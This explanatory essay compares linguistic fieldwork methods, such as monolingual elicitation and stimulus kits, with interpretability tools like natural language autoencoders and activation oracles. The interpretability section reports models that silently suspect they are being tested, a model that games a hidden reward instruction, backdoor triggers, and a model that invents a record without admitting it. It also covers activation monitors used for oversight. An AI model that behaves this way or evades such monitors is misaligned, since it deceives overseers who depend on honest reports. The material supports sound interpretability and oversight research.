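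Conversation in Phola gave much better evidence. One woman told González Pérez to go "down" to the house where he was staying, which stood downhill from her. When he asked, "Where?", she pointed at its second floor, which was higher than she was, but still used the words for "down". The words evidently follow the slope of the land, even when the thing being pointed at is higher than the speaker. The translation "that down there" would have hidden this.

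Speakers also correct learners. Recorded stories contain only things that people do say, so they give no direct evidence about what speakers would reject. When González Pérez tried a phrase for "It's very far", a woman told him that he had to say it another way. He asked whether anybody said it his way, and she answered that people from Zhabadie, a nearby village, did, so his mistake revealed a difference between two dialects.

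Some discoveries about a language would be hard to plan for. R. M. W. Dixon, who worked on the Australian language Dyirbal, joined a group of speakers looking for a traditional site and heard a rare demonstrative meaning "that thing remembered from the past". Daniel Everett, a former student of Pike, lived for twenty years among the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon. He had tried many times to elicit their words for "left hand" and "right hand". Then, on a walk through the jungle, he overheard someone tell another person to "turn upriver", although there was no river nearby. Everett realised that Pirahã speakers gave directions by the river and not by the body. His earlier questions could not have worked, however he phrased them, because they assumed a left-right distinction that the language didn't use for directions.

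Speaking the language also has social advantages. A fieldworker who speaks it can talk to people who know no other language, often women and the elderly. One gifted Phola teacher had turned down group sessions in Mandarin with polite excuses, such as not being able to see well. In Phola, he explained that other people talked over him and told him he was wrong, and that he would happily work one to one.

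### What it costs, and what can go wrong

Everett estimates that learning the language adds six months to a project, which is a lot if the funding lasts a year. During those months, a newcomer who barely speaks the language can easily cause offence. Some communities have regarded an outsider's attempts to learn their language as intrusive. The method is also unnecessary in most places. Linguists rarely work with people who speak only one language, according to the University of Oregon's account of its own demonstration.

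Speakers may skew the data by simplifying what they say for a learner, which linguists call *foreigner talk*, or by copying the learner's phrasing, including phrasing they would not normally use. González Pérez takes both worries seriously but cites the linguist Nicholas Evans's suggestion that a fieldworker's growing fluency may reduce foreigner talk.

Speakers can also hold things back from an outsider. Everett (2004), in *Coherent Fieldwork*, reports that Pirahã has two rare sounds that people don't use around outsiders who don't speak it. An ordinary demonstration would miss them. This is a reason to learn Pirahã, but also a reason not to treat a beginner's recordings as a sample of how people normally talk.

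Thomas has further doubts about the demonstrations, which were partly theatre. The linguist Adam Makkai once appeared as Pike's unknown speaker, made up as an elderly Hungarian peasant. In the 1977 film, Pike has his back to the speaker for most of the session and repeatedly interrupts him when they check the translations, which could keep the speaker from correcting mistakes. Pike also assumed that a Javanese speaker would understand his pointing, his gaze and his expectant looks. Gesture was partly serving as a contact language, and if the two men had read a gesture differently, the whiteboard would not have shown it.

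González Pérez calls the claim that monolingual fieldwork yields better data "largely unsubstantiated" and finds only one quantitative study, by Hannah Sarvasy. It concerns a University of California course in which students worked on Logooli, a Bantu language, and used only Logooli for the first quarter. Sarvasy compared monolingual with bilingual sessions and, as González Pérez reports, found that the monolingual ones gave more and better data, even in the first session. But *Monolingual fieldwork in and beyond the classroom* (2015), Sarvasy's paper on the course, relies on two transcripts. Some of the gain in quantity is also almost automatic, since bilingual sessions are partly in English.

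González Pérez's evidence consists of conversations chosen to illustrate the method's benefits. They show convincingly that it can uncover distinctions that translation hides, particularly in words such as *this* and *that*, whose use depends on the situation, but they can't show that it is the best use of limited fieldwork time. The project also wasn't strictly monolingual. On his first trip, González Pérez used Mandarin to collect Phola sentences for asking about Phola, and he does not recommend avoiding contact languages altogether. Still, monolingual fieldwork can support a full description of a language. Sarvasy (2024) says in *language documentation, language learning, & participant* that her grammar of Nungon, a language of Papua New Guinea, came from such fieldwork.

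### Which language, and who chooses the topic?

Experienced fieldworkers disagree about how strictly to avoid translation. Everett (2001), in *Monolingual field research*, argues that linguists should work monolingually whenever they can, even if other methods are available. Elsewhere he has called working through another language a "cheat". Dixon also wants fieldworkers to learn the language, but tells them to begin in the local contact language and gradually use it less.

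Dixon is stricter than Everett about *elicitation*, which means obtaining data by giving a speaker a chosen stimulus or task. He writes that asking for particular words or constructions out of context "should play no role whatsoever in linguistic fieldwork". Alexandra Aikhenvald similarly ranks living in a community and recording its everyday speech above interviews on a narrow subject. She calls the usual classroom exercise, in which students ask a speaker to translate sentences, "highly lamentable malpractice". Everett, by contrast, is willing to look for a particular construction, as long as he does so in the language itself.

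All three agree that a linguist should live among speakers and learn from them. But a linguist who avoids English can still decide what every conversation will be about, as Pike did. Everett's experience gives Dixon and Aikhenvald some support, because he found a Pirahã relative clause (as in "the man *who left*") by listening to people talk to each other, after fourteen months of formal work had failed to produce one. González Pérez's questions about the short man suggest that asking can also help, since the speakers might never have compared the two men's heights unasked. To find unfamiliar categories, it seems sensible to listen first and then ask about what one has heard.

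### Learning a model's categories from use

None of these linguists was writing about language models, so this comparison is only an analogy. Suppose a researcher notices that a model treats sentences about people, companies and gods alike. Following Pike, the researcher would give the group a meaningless name, such as "group 17", rather than label it "agents" straight away. They would then learn what the group covers from use, by reading many of its sentences, including marginal ones that don't fit their first guess.

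The next step is to use the term oneself. González Pérez tried out Phola phrases without being sure they were right, and a researcher could likewise write new sentences and predict which of them the model will put in group 17. The researcher might predict that the group will include a sentence about a ghost, and perhaps one about a football team, but not one about a thermostat. If the model leaves out the ghost and includes the thermostat, that is the closest thing to a correction. It is less informative than a Phola speaker's correction, because a speaker can also explain it, for example by adding that people in the next village do say it that way. The researcher has to find the reason by trying more sentences.

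An English description comes last, once the predictions are reliable. It is then a claim that can turn out to be false, just as the Javanese speaker could have told Pike that his guesses were wrong.

The analogy is weakest where the fieldworker relies on words. A linguist can overhear and repeat the Korean verb *kkita*, but a model may have no word for group 17, only a pattern in its activations or behaviour. Researchers have also tried teaching models new words for such groups. Chatbots also often agree with their users, so a model may answer yes to "Is a ghost in group 17?" just as a villager might say yes to a beginner out of politeness. It would be safer to give the model a task in which the grouping affects the answer, without revealing which answer is expected.

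If a researcher asks a chatbot in English what the members of group 17 have in common, English becomes the contact language. The chatbot will nearly always give a plausible answer, but that answer may fit the group no better than *nà* fits a Phola word for something downhill.

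## Does translating activations into English import English categories?

To find out what the members of group 17 have in common, a researcher can use one of several newer tools that translate a model's activations directly into English, instead of asking a chatbot. These tools act as interpreters. Unlike a probe, which needs a label in advance, they may describe something that nobody thought to ask about. But the researcher then has only the interpreter's words to go on, and a translation can replace an unfamiliar distinction with a familiar one, which is partly why some fieldworkers avoid interpreters.

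### From activation to English and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses to audit them. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into a short English text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Nobody tells the verbaliser what the activation means. Its main training works as follows:

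1. Run ordinary text through the model under study and save the activation *h* at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through for the main Claude versions. Rescale it to length 1.
2. Give *h* to the verbaliser, a copy of the same model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and *h* takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages, *z*.
3. Give *z* to the reconstructor, another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that *h* came from. A final linear step converts its last activation into a guess, *ĥ*.
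4. Measure the squared distance between the two, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², by subtracting entry from entry, squaring the differences and adding them up.
5. Adjust both models. The reconstructor's guess moves closer to *h*, and descriptions that led to smaller errors become more likely.

The *reconstruction loss*, *L*, is the error in step 4 averaged over many activations. Researchers usually report it as the *fraction of variance explained*:

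*FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always output the mean, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations were 0.50 to the mean and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

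### Where people's categories come in

The loss doesn't require English, or even readable text. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output degenerated into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The warm start alone brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

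Claude saw only the texts, not the activations, and its instructions suggested headings such as syntax, genre, register and narrative momentum. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and accept that it introduces unknown biases. So the verbaliser learns a human scheme for describing texts before training rewards it for helping to reconstruct activations.

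Training then penalises the verbaliser for drifting from that scheme, by comparing its word choices with those it made just after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). This keeps the text readable, but it also discourages the verbaliser from developing a way of describing activations that Claude would not have used.

Writing in English is probably less of a restriction than these two choices. English has no word for *kkita*, but an English speaker can still describe it as "fits tightly together". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the verbaliser's texts into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depends little on English words in particular. But training doesn't reward a careful paraphrase of an unfamiliar grouping over a familiar phrase that leads to an equally good reconstruction.

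Later training might remove what Claude introduced. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters first ended each of Claude's summaries with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but stopped entirely within the first 12% of the reconstruction training. Next, they had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its summaries. That disappeared too, apart from a couple of mentions such as "Carthage College". The texts were limited to 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor.

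In their third experiment, they told Claude to make only false statements about each text and compared the result with an ordinary autoencoder. Another Claude model judged what share of the verbaliser's claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
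| false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the other one, though almost everything it produced was false. This may be partly because Claude usually quoted the last words of a text correctly even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraphs of ordinary summaries, which describe the last token, reached 0.67.

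These experiments suggest that imported ideas survive training when they vary with the text. Praise of Carthage was the same for every activation, so it carried no information. The false statements varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to use them. Human categories such as genre and register also vary with the text, and there is no reason to expect training to remove them. Similarly, when grammarians gave English nouns Latin cases, readers could use the descriptions even though the categories were foreign to English.

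Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by the standards of 2026, and larger autoencoders produce fewer false claims. The experiment still shows that a thoroughly wrong description can get a good reconstruction score.

### What a round trip can check

Translators often check their work by *back-translation*. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the text back, and someone compares the result with the original. If "Don't take this medicine with milk" comes back as "Take this medicine with milk", at least one of the translators made a mistake.

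A good match is harder to interpret. Suppose one translator puts "She put the cassette in its case" into Korean with *kkita*, and another translates it back. The second translator knows that cassettes go inside their cases and writes "in". "She put the ring on her finger" also goes into Korean with *kkita* and comes back with "on". *Kkita* means neither "in" nor "on", but both sentences come back unchanged because the second translator inferred the preposition from the nouns. A reconstructor can likewise recover an activation from whatever clues the text contains, including ones a reader would miss.

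Back-translation is also a better check when the two translators work independently. The verbaliser and the reconstructor start as copies of one model, learn from the same summaries and then train together, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the texts and shuffling their parts, and reconstruction worsened only a little. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite explanations from one publicly released autoencoder. This worsened reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting another activation's explanation would have. So the reconstructor seems to respond to roughly the meaning a person would take from the words. But a paraphrase of a false claim is still false, so these checks cannot show that the texts are accurate.

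Šekrst and Geld illustrate the general point with an invented explanation that links an activation to apologetic vocabulary, then adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. In that case, the score would hardly change if the second half were missing or false. They grant that such a clause can affect the reconstruction, but the score then depends on how it changes the reconstruction, not on whether it is true.

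Denamganaï's main experiment fits this argument. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare the verbaliser's explanation of an activation with rival explanations. The original won all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Against rivals with a single claim changed to something false, it won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test may be a little unfair, because Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's explanation as the true one. If the claim was already false before it was changed, there was no reason for the original to win.

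### Is the unexplained part what English can't say?

If English descriptions recover 60% to 80% of the variance, it is tempting to treat the other 20% to 40% as the part of the model's thinking that English cannot express. It would then measure how much of the model is alien to us. This inference doesn't hold up, because several ordinary limitations would produce the same gap:

- **Too little training.** The fraction of variance explained kept rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic reached 0.75 with 100,000 documents, while the Carthage experimenters reached 0.70 with 20,000. English was equally expressive both times.
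- **Too little room.** An activation has thousands of entries, and the verbaliser has to describe it in fewer than 500 tokens.
- **Weak translators.** The verbaliser may not have learned to mention something, or the reconstructor may not have learned what to do with it.
- **The penalty.** A verbaliser that has to keep to Claude's style may leave out things that a freer style could express.
- **Differences that don't matter.** Activations can preserve details that play no part in what a model does, as the networks that retained an irrelevant *c* did. There may be nothing there to say.

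Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide a direct counterexample. They tested whether someone could tell from a verbaliser's output which of three historical periods a passage of prose came from. Performance improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. English can express "nineteenth century", and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser included less of this information because using the space for other details helped the reconstructor more.

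A high score also doesn't mean that English has described most of what is in the activations. Of the three Claude autoencoders, the one for Opus 4.6 explained the smallest fraction of variance but did best on four of five tests of whether its explanations contained information the researchers expected to find.

Some of the gap could still be inexpressible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that sets off some behaviour, may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and have not found it an obstacle in their audits. A percentage alone can't identify something English expresses badly, but a researcher could make a stronger case by studying the leftover vector, *h* − *ĥ*. If some part of it recurred across many inputs, affected the model's output and remained after longer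 training and longer descriptions, it would be a reasonable candidate.

### Explanations that invent details

Natural language autoencoders also *confabulate*, meaning they make fluent claims with no basis in the input. When the input is a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

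These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model intends or believes are much harder to check, and their error rate could be higher or lower.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though this pattern was noisy. They advise reading explanations for themes rather than individual claims. This is sensible for an audit but awkward for studying categories, because a theme is usually a broad, familiar heading, while the boundary of a category depends on details, such as whether group 17 includes a ghost but not a thermostat. The advice therefore leads readers to the level of detail at which their own categories fit most easily.

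Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final round of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they trained with this reward for longer, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward also depended on facts that the judging model could verify from the text, so it did not directly encourage correct descriptions of the model's processing.

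### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A better test of an explanation is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's explanation of the activation at the line break mentioned rabbits before the model had begun the second line. The researchers edited that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. Changing activations in this way while the model is running is called *steering*.

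With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and switched to "mouse" or "house" about equally often, but the procedure worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers entirely replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme, although this replacement did work on an older model, Haiku 3.5, at a different layer.

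So the explanation was connected to something that influences the rhyme, but this doesn't establish that the model has a category corresponding to "planned rhyme word". The edit might have changed the topic of the poem, or just made the word "mouse" more likely. The edit also changed three words at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

A second experiment tested whether steering depends on adding the target word to the explanation. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the English explanation of the model's activations and steered with the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers, although the edit had not added the word "odd". The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captured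 what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect on a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain kind of answer. The model's behaviour was also brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### What an unprompted interpreter can notice

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the message contained any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the question but not the answer, and later found such data. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask the right question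 beforehand. Like Bloomfield, who waited for speakers to volunteer sentences, they learned something because they had not chosen the topic. However, they discovered an unexpected use of a familiar category, "Russian speaker", rather than a new category.

The boundary of a familiar category can also be uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never expressed it openly. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that the underlying state might reflect how artificial a prompt looks rather than a suspicion of being tested.

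That objection applies more to the realism experiment than to another one, in which the researchers steered with a direction derived from prompts that stated outright that the model was being tested. Still, the label "suspects a test" may be too narrow. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations may sometimes reflect the topic of testing rather than a belief about the model's own situation. Trying the method on clumsy but genuine requests and on well-disguised tests would help separate these possibilities.

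### Interpreters that answer questions

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained one partly on questions whose answers they already knew, for instance because an instruction in the original prompt determined them. They also trained it to predict the text around an activation. In one demonstration, the oracle identified the word "tree" from the activations of a model that had learned to hint at the word without saying it.

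Researchers can ask an oracle about exactly what interests them and get an answer in full sentences, but their question supplies the category. "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" has much the same weakness as "How do you say *in*?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find such errors harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because an oracle can fit a made-up answer to the question.

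Oracles can also do well for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes *text inversion*, in which a tool reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers from that text, as any reader could. Verbalisers may do this too, but it can't fully explain their results. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, received identical text, and one verbaliser gave three different answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied a verbaliser to activations that no text had produced. They added and subtracted activations to form analogies, like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and the verbaliser mostly named the expected result.

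### Interpreters limited to single words

The *Jacobian lens* gives a simpler output, a list of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. A *Jacobian* is a table that records how much each entry of one list would change if each entry of another changed slightly. Here the tables relate an activation to what the model computes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer. The map shows which tokens an activation would tend to promote. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each cluster and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor results. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

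The lens produces tokens, not sentences, so its output can't contain an invented story about intentions, and it needs no summaries by Claude. But it can show only concepts that a token can express. For a model with a category like *kkita*, it might return "in", "on" and "tight", and the reader would have to guess what connects them. The vocabulary usually covers many languages, so a piece of a Korean word might appear as well, but a category that no language has a word for would show up only as scattered tokens that hint at it. The improved lens also filters out tokens that look spurious, which could easily include those for an unfamiliar category. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to phrases, which helps with names and technical terms, but the candidate phrases it scores are still made of existing words.

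### How far to rely on them

For audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using a verbaliser to form hypotheses and then testing them with other methods, which may require more resources. Šekrst and Geld object that there may be nothing to test a hypothesis against when it concerns strategic deception or a hidden goal in a deployed model. Anthropic nevertheless expects to need such tools more. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its working.

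A rough description may be enough for monitoring, where it only has to prompt a closer look. Finding a model's own categories is harder, partly because these tools usually describe one activation at a time. Suppose a model groups tight-fitting things together, as Korean does. A verbaliser might describe one activation as "inserting a cassette into its case" and another as "putting a ring on a finger". Both descriptions would be accurate and would reconstruct their activations well, but neither would show that the model treats the two scenes alike. The researcher would have the same problem as the linguist with the translation list, and a more accurate verbaliser would not help.

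One possible remedy is to average the activations for several scenes and describe the average. What the scenes share remains, and the rest tends to cancel out. Bazzani and Mossing tried something similar with neighbouring positions in a transcript. When a model had invented a record and failed to admit it, averaging over more of the invented passage made this easier to detect, but averaging weakened the signal of a secret word that showed up mainly at one position. With separate scenes, the researcher would have to choose which ones to average, and if they were grouped under the English headings "in" and "on", the cassette and the ring would never be averaged together.

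## How do stimulus kits show where a language draws its boundaries?

A *stimulus kit* is a standard set of objects, pictures or film clips that a linguist asks every speaker to describe. The linguist then groups the items that speakers described with the same word. If the kit includes a cassette going into its case and a ring going onto a finger, Korean speakers will say *kkita* for both, so the linguist can group the two scenes without translating the verb.

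### Finding the limits of "a few"

The guide by Majid starts with choosing a question that a set of stimuli can answer. One of its examples is a language with four grammatical numbers: singular, dual (for two things), *paucal* (for a few) and plural. A linguist may wonder whether the paucal means exactly four, whether it can cover two, and where it gives way to the plural. Majid suggests showing speakers pictures of different quantities of various objects. Suppose ten speakers described such pictures as follows:

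| Objects in the picture | Dual | Paucal | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A stimulus kit can locate a boundary only to within the gap between neighbouring stimuli. The paucal in this language, the form for "a few", starts at three, and speakers disagree about whether it still applies at around six. If the pictures had shown only two, four and ten objects, the same speakers' answers would have fitted the meaning "exactly four".

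The variety of objects matters too. If speakers switched to the plural at seven dogs but not until 15 ants, the paucal would mean something like "fewer than you might expect", and no range of numbers would define it.

### Deciding what to vary

Events of breaking, unlike numbers, have no ready-made order, so a linguist who studies verbs for them has to decide which differences to build into the etic grid. *The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics chose film clips for this purpose, using distinctions that fieldworkers had met in other languages and mistakes that children had made. One English-speaking child of 20 months said "Open. Cut." while pulling a section of grapefruit apart. Another, almost three, said "Don't break my coat" when someone tugged at it. Such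 mistakes suggest similarities between events that some language might express with a single verb. The researchers therefore added clips of opening, peeling and taking things apart, which English-speaking adults would not normally call cutting or breaking.

No kit can include everything. Majid estimates that a speaker needs about 15 minutes to describe 60 items without follow-up questions. With much longer sets, people get bored or start repeating a few stock answers.

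### Collecting and coding the descriptions

Speakers don't necessarily describe what the researcher had in mind. When fieldworkers showed videos of a woman with short hair, people commented on her gender. In a study from the 1960s, some groups had more to say about the white border of a photograph than about the picture. Majid recommends briefly familiarising speakers with the task, using two or three practice items of the same kind as the real ones.

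The researcher should then collect free descriptions of the whole set before asking what else a speaker could say. Explicit questions about words make people reflect on their language instead of just using it. The linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and similar containers. Their answers formed a perfectly regular scale when they named the drawings, but were much less regular when Labov asked whether they could call a drawing a cup or a mug.

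Follow-up questions can clarify how two words are related when speakers' first answers differ. Levinson and Meira (2003), in *‘Natural Concepts’ in the Spatial Topological Domain*, report that when four speakers of Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, were shown a drawing of clothes pinned to a line, two used *p:uu* for the clothes' location and two used *'nedê*. The speakers who had said *'nedê* also accepted *p:uu*, but those who had said *p:uu* would not switch to *'nedê*. Levinson and Meira conclude that *p:uu* means "attached to" and that *'nedê* is a narrower term within it, roughly "attached by spiking". From the first answers alone, a linguist might have concluded that the speakers disagreed about the border between two separate categories.

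Next, the researcher transcribes the recordings and marks answers that are off target. For example, a speaker who says "the table is under the cup" hasn't shown how the language describes the cup's location. Some languages have colour words that also convey texture or succulence, so if a speaker calls a colour chip "fresh", a researcher who discards the answer as irrelevant may be losing evidence that the grid varies the wrong property.

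Finally, the researcher lists the stimuli in a spreadsheet with a column for each speaker and sorts the rows by term. The stimuli that share a term make up its extension, as far as the kit can show. Majid also advises checking how people use the word elsewhere, since its most typical uses may fall outside the kit.

### An apple on a plate

One drawing in a kit for studying words like *in* and *on* shows an apple inside a ring. A speaker who recognises the ring may say that the apple is "in" it, but one who mistakes the ring for a plate may say "on". If speakers of only one language made this mistake, a researcher might take their answers as evidence that the language has an unusual spatial category.

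*A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere* (Bohnemeyer, 2011) gives another example, a picture that Westerners interpret as a horse at full gallop but in which Arrernte children saw a dead horse lying in the dirt. Bohnemeyer's "golden rule" is that an answer is evidence about a speaker's language only once the researcher knows how the speaker understood the stimulus and the task, and what they meant by the answer.

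Even a simple question can elicit the wrong kind of answer. If a researcher points to a drawing and asks, "Where is the cup?", the speaker could reasonably answer, "Right here, in the picture." To prevent this, Bohnemeyer suggests having the speaker imagine talking to someone who is looking for the cup and knows where the table is, when neither person can see either object.

### The matching game

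In a *matching game*, two speakers each have the same set of pictures, with a screen between them. The director describes a picture, and the matcher tries to find it. They talk until both are satisfied, set the picture aside, and go on to the next. At the end they lift the screen and compare their choices.

The researcher takes no part in the conversation, so the players have no reason to simplify their speech for a learner. They are also unlikely to think about grammar while they are trying to win. The game can also give players a reason to mention a difference they might otherwise leave out. If the Phola speakers who at first didn't mention the short man's height had been playing with a second picture, of a taller man who also failed to reach the object, the director would have had to distinguish the two men.

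A wrong match can be informative because it suggests that the director's words fitted both pictures. But the conversations vary a lot, which makes them harder to compare than one-line answers, and the researcher has to bring two people together and record their matches. The researcher still chooses the pictures, and if no two of them differ in how tightly things fit, the players may never mention tightness.

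### From shared words to a map

A researcher with dozens of stimuli and several languages can't rely on reading the spreadsheet. Majid warns that people readily see correlations that don't exist and overlook ones that do. The usual solution is to calculate how differently the languages treat each pair of stimuli. For each language, Levinson and Meira used this formula:

*D = (total terms − terms used for both pictures) / total terms*

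Speakers of Tiriyó, a language of Brazil and Suriname, used 16 spatial terms for the whole set of pictures. Two of those terms applied to both picture 2 and picture 54, so *D* = (16 − 2)/16, or about 0.88. A pair that shares no term scores 1. Levinson and Meira then added up the scores from all the languages they studied.

English has two terms for an apple in a bowl, a cassette in its case, a ring on a finger and a cup on a table. Korean has three, one of which, *kkita*, covers both the cassette and the ring.

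| Pair | English | Korean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, cassette | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| cassette, ring | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| ring, cup | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| any other pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

*Multidimensional scaling* turns such totals into a map. A computer program places the items as points and moves them until pairs with higher totals are farther apart, as nearly as possible. These four scenes fit on a straight line in the order apple, cassette, ring, cup. A researcher might describe the line as running from loose containment through tight fit to resting on a surface. Nobody entered that scale into the program, and neither language has a word for it. But the description is the researcher's own, and others would fit the four points equally well.

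*Cluster analysis* uses similar information to sort the stimuli into groups, typically by joining the most similar ones first. *How similar are semantic categories in closely related languages* (Majid, Gullberg and colleagues, 2007) used it to compare verbs of cutting and breaking in English, German, Dutch and Swedish. A third technique, *correspondence analysis*, also makes a map and ranks its dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for.

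### Three kits and their results

| Kit | Stimuli | Languages | Speakers per language | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Color Survey | 330 colour chips | 110, all unwritten | 24 on average | name each chip, then pick the best example of each colour word |
| Topological picture series | 71 line drawings | 9, all unrelated | 1 to 26 | answer "Where is the cup?" and similar questions |
| Cut and break clips | 61 film clips | 28 | 3 on average | describe what happened |

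**Colour.** In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw their basic colour words from a universal set of 11 categories. They had studied 20 languages, usually through a single speaker who lived near San Francisco and also spoke English. The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response to criticism of that sample. *World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, explains that linguist-missionaries took a kit of colour chips to speakers around the world. The kit had 320 chips in 40 hues and eight levels of lightness, plus ten in black, white and greys. Speakers saw the chips one at a time in a fixed, scrambled order. The original instructions, which Fathom reproduces, allow about 40 minutes for the naming, or seven seconds a chip, and recommend doing it in the shade on a sunny day.

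Most of the languages had a single word covering green and blue, and almost none had separate words for pink or orange. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, nevertheless found that the centres of colour categories cluster in similar places across languages. They calculated the central chip for each speaker's use of each word. An average of 153 of these centres fell on each of the chips at the centres of the 11 basic English colour words, compared with 61 on each of the other chips. The boundaries between categories varied much more than the centres.

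**Space.** The topological pictures show scenes like a cup on a table, a stamp on an envelope and an earring in an ear. Levinson and Meira tested the common assumption that all languages have words for a few basic relations such as "in" and "on". When they compared four of their languages in detail, they found no two pictures in the "in" and "on" areas that all four languages grouped together. The only group of three pictures shared by all four was a set of "under" scenes. Some categories were very unlike English ones. Tiriyó, for example, has one word for being in water and another for hanging astride something.

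Scaling the results from all nine languages revealed looser tendencies. Pictures of things inside containers formed a cluster. Pictures of small objects above a surface formed another, whether or not the objects touched it, although English divides these scenes between *on* and *over*. A large cluster in the middle contained attached things, including papers on a spike, apples on a tree and letters on a T-shirt. Theories based on European languages had not predicted a category of attachment. The map is provisional, though, because removing Basque alone makes the "under" and "near" pictures merge with the "in" pictures.

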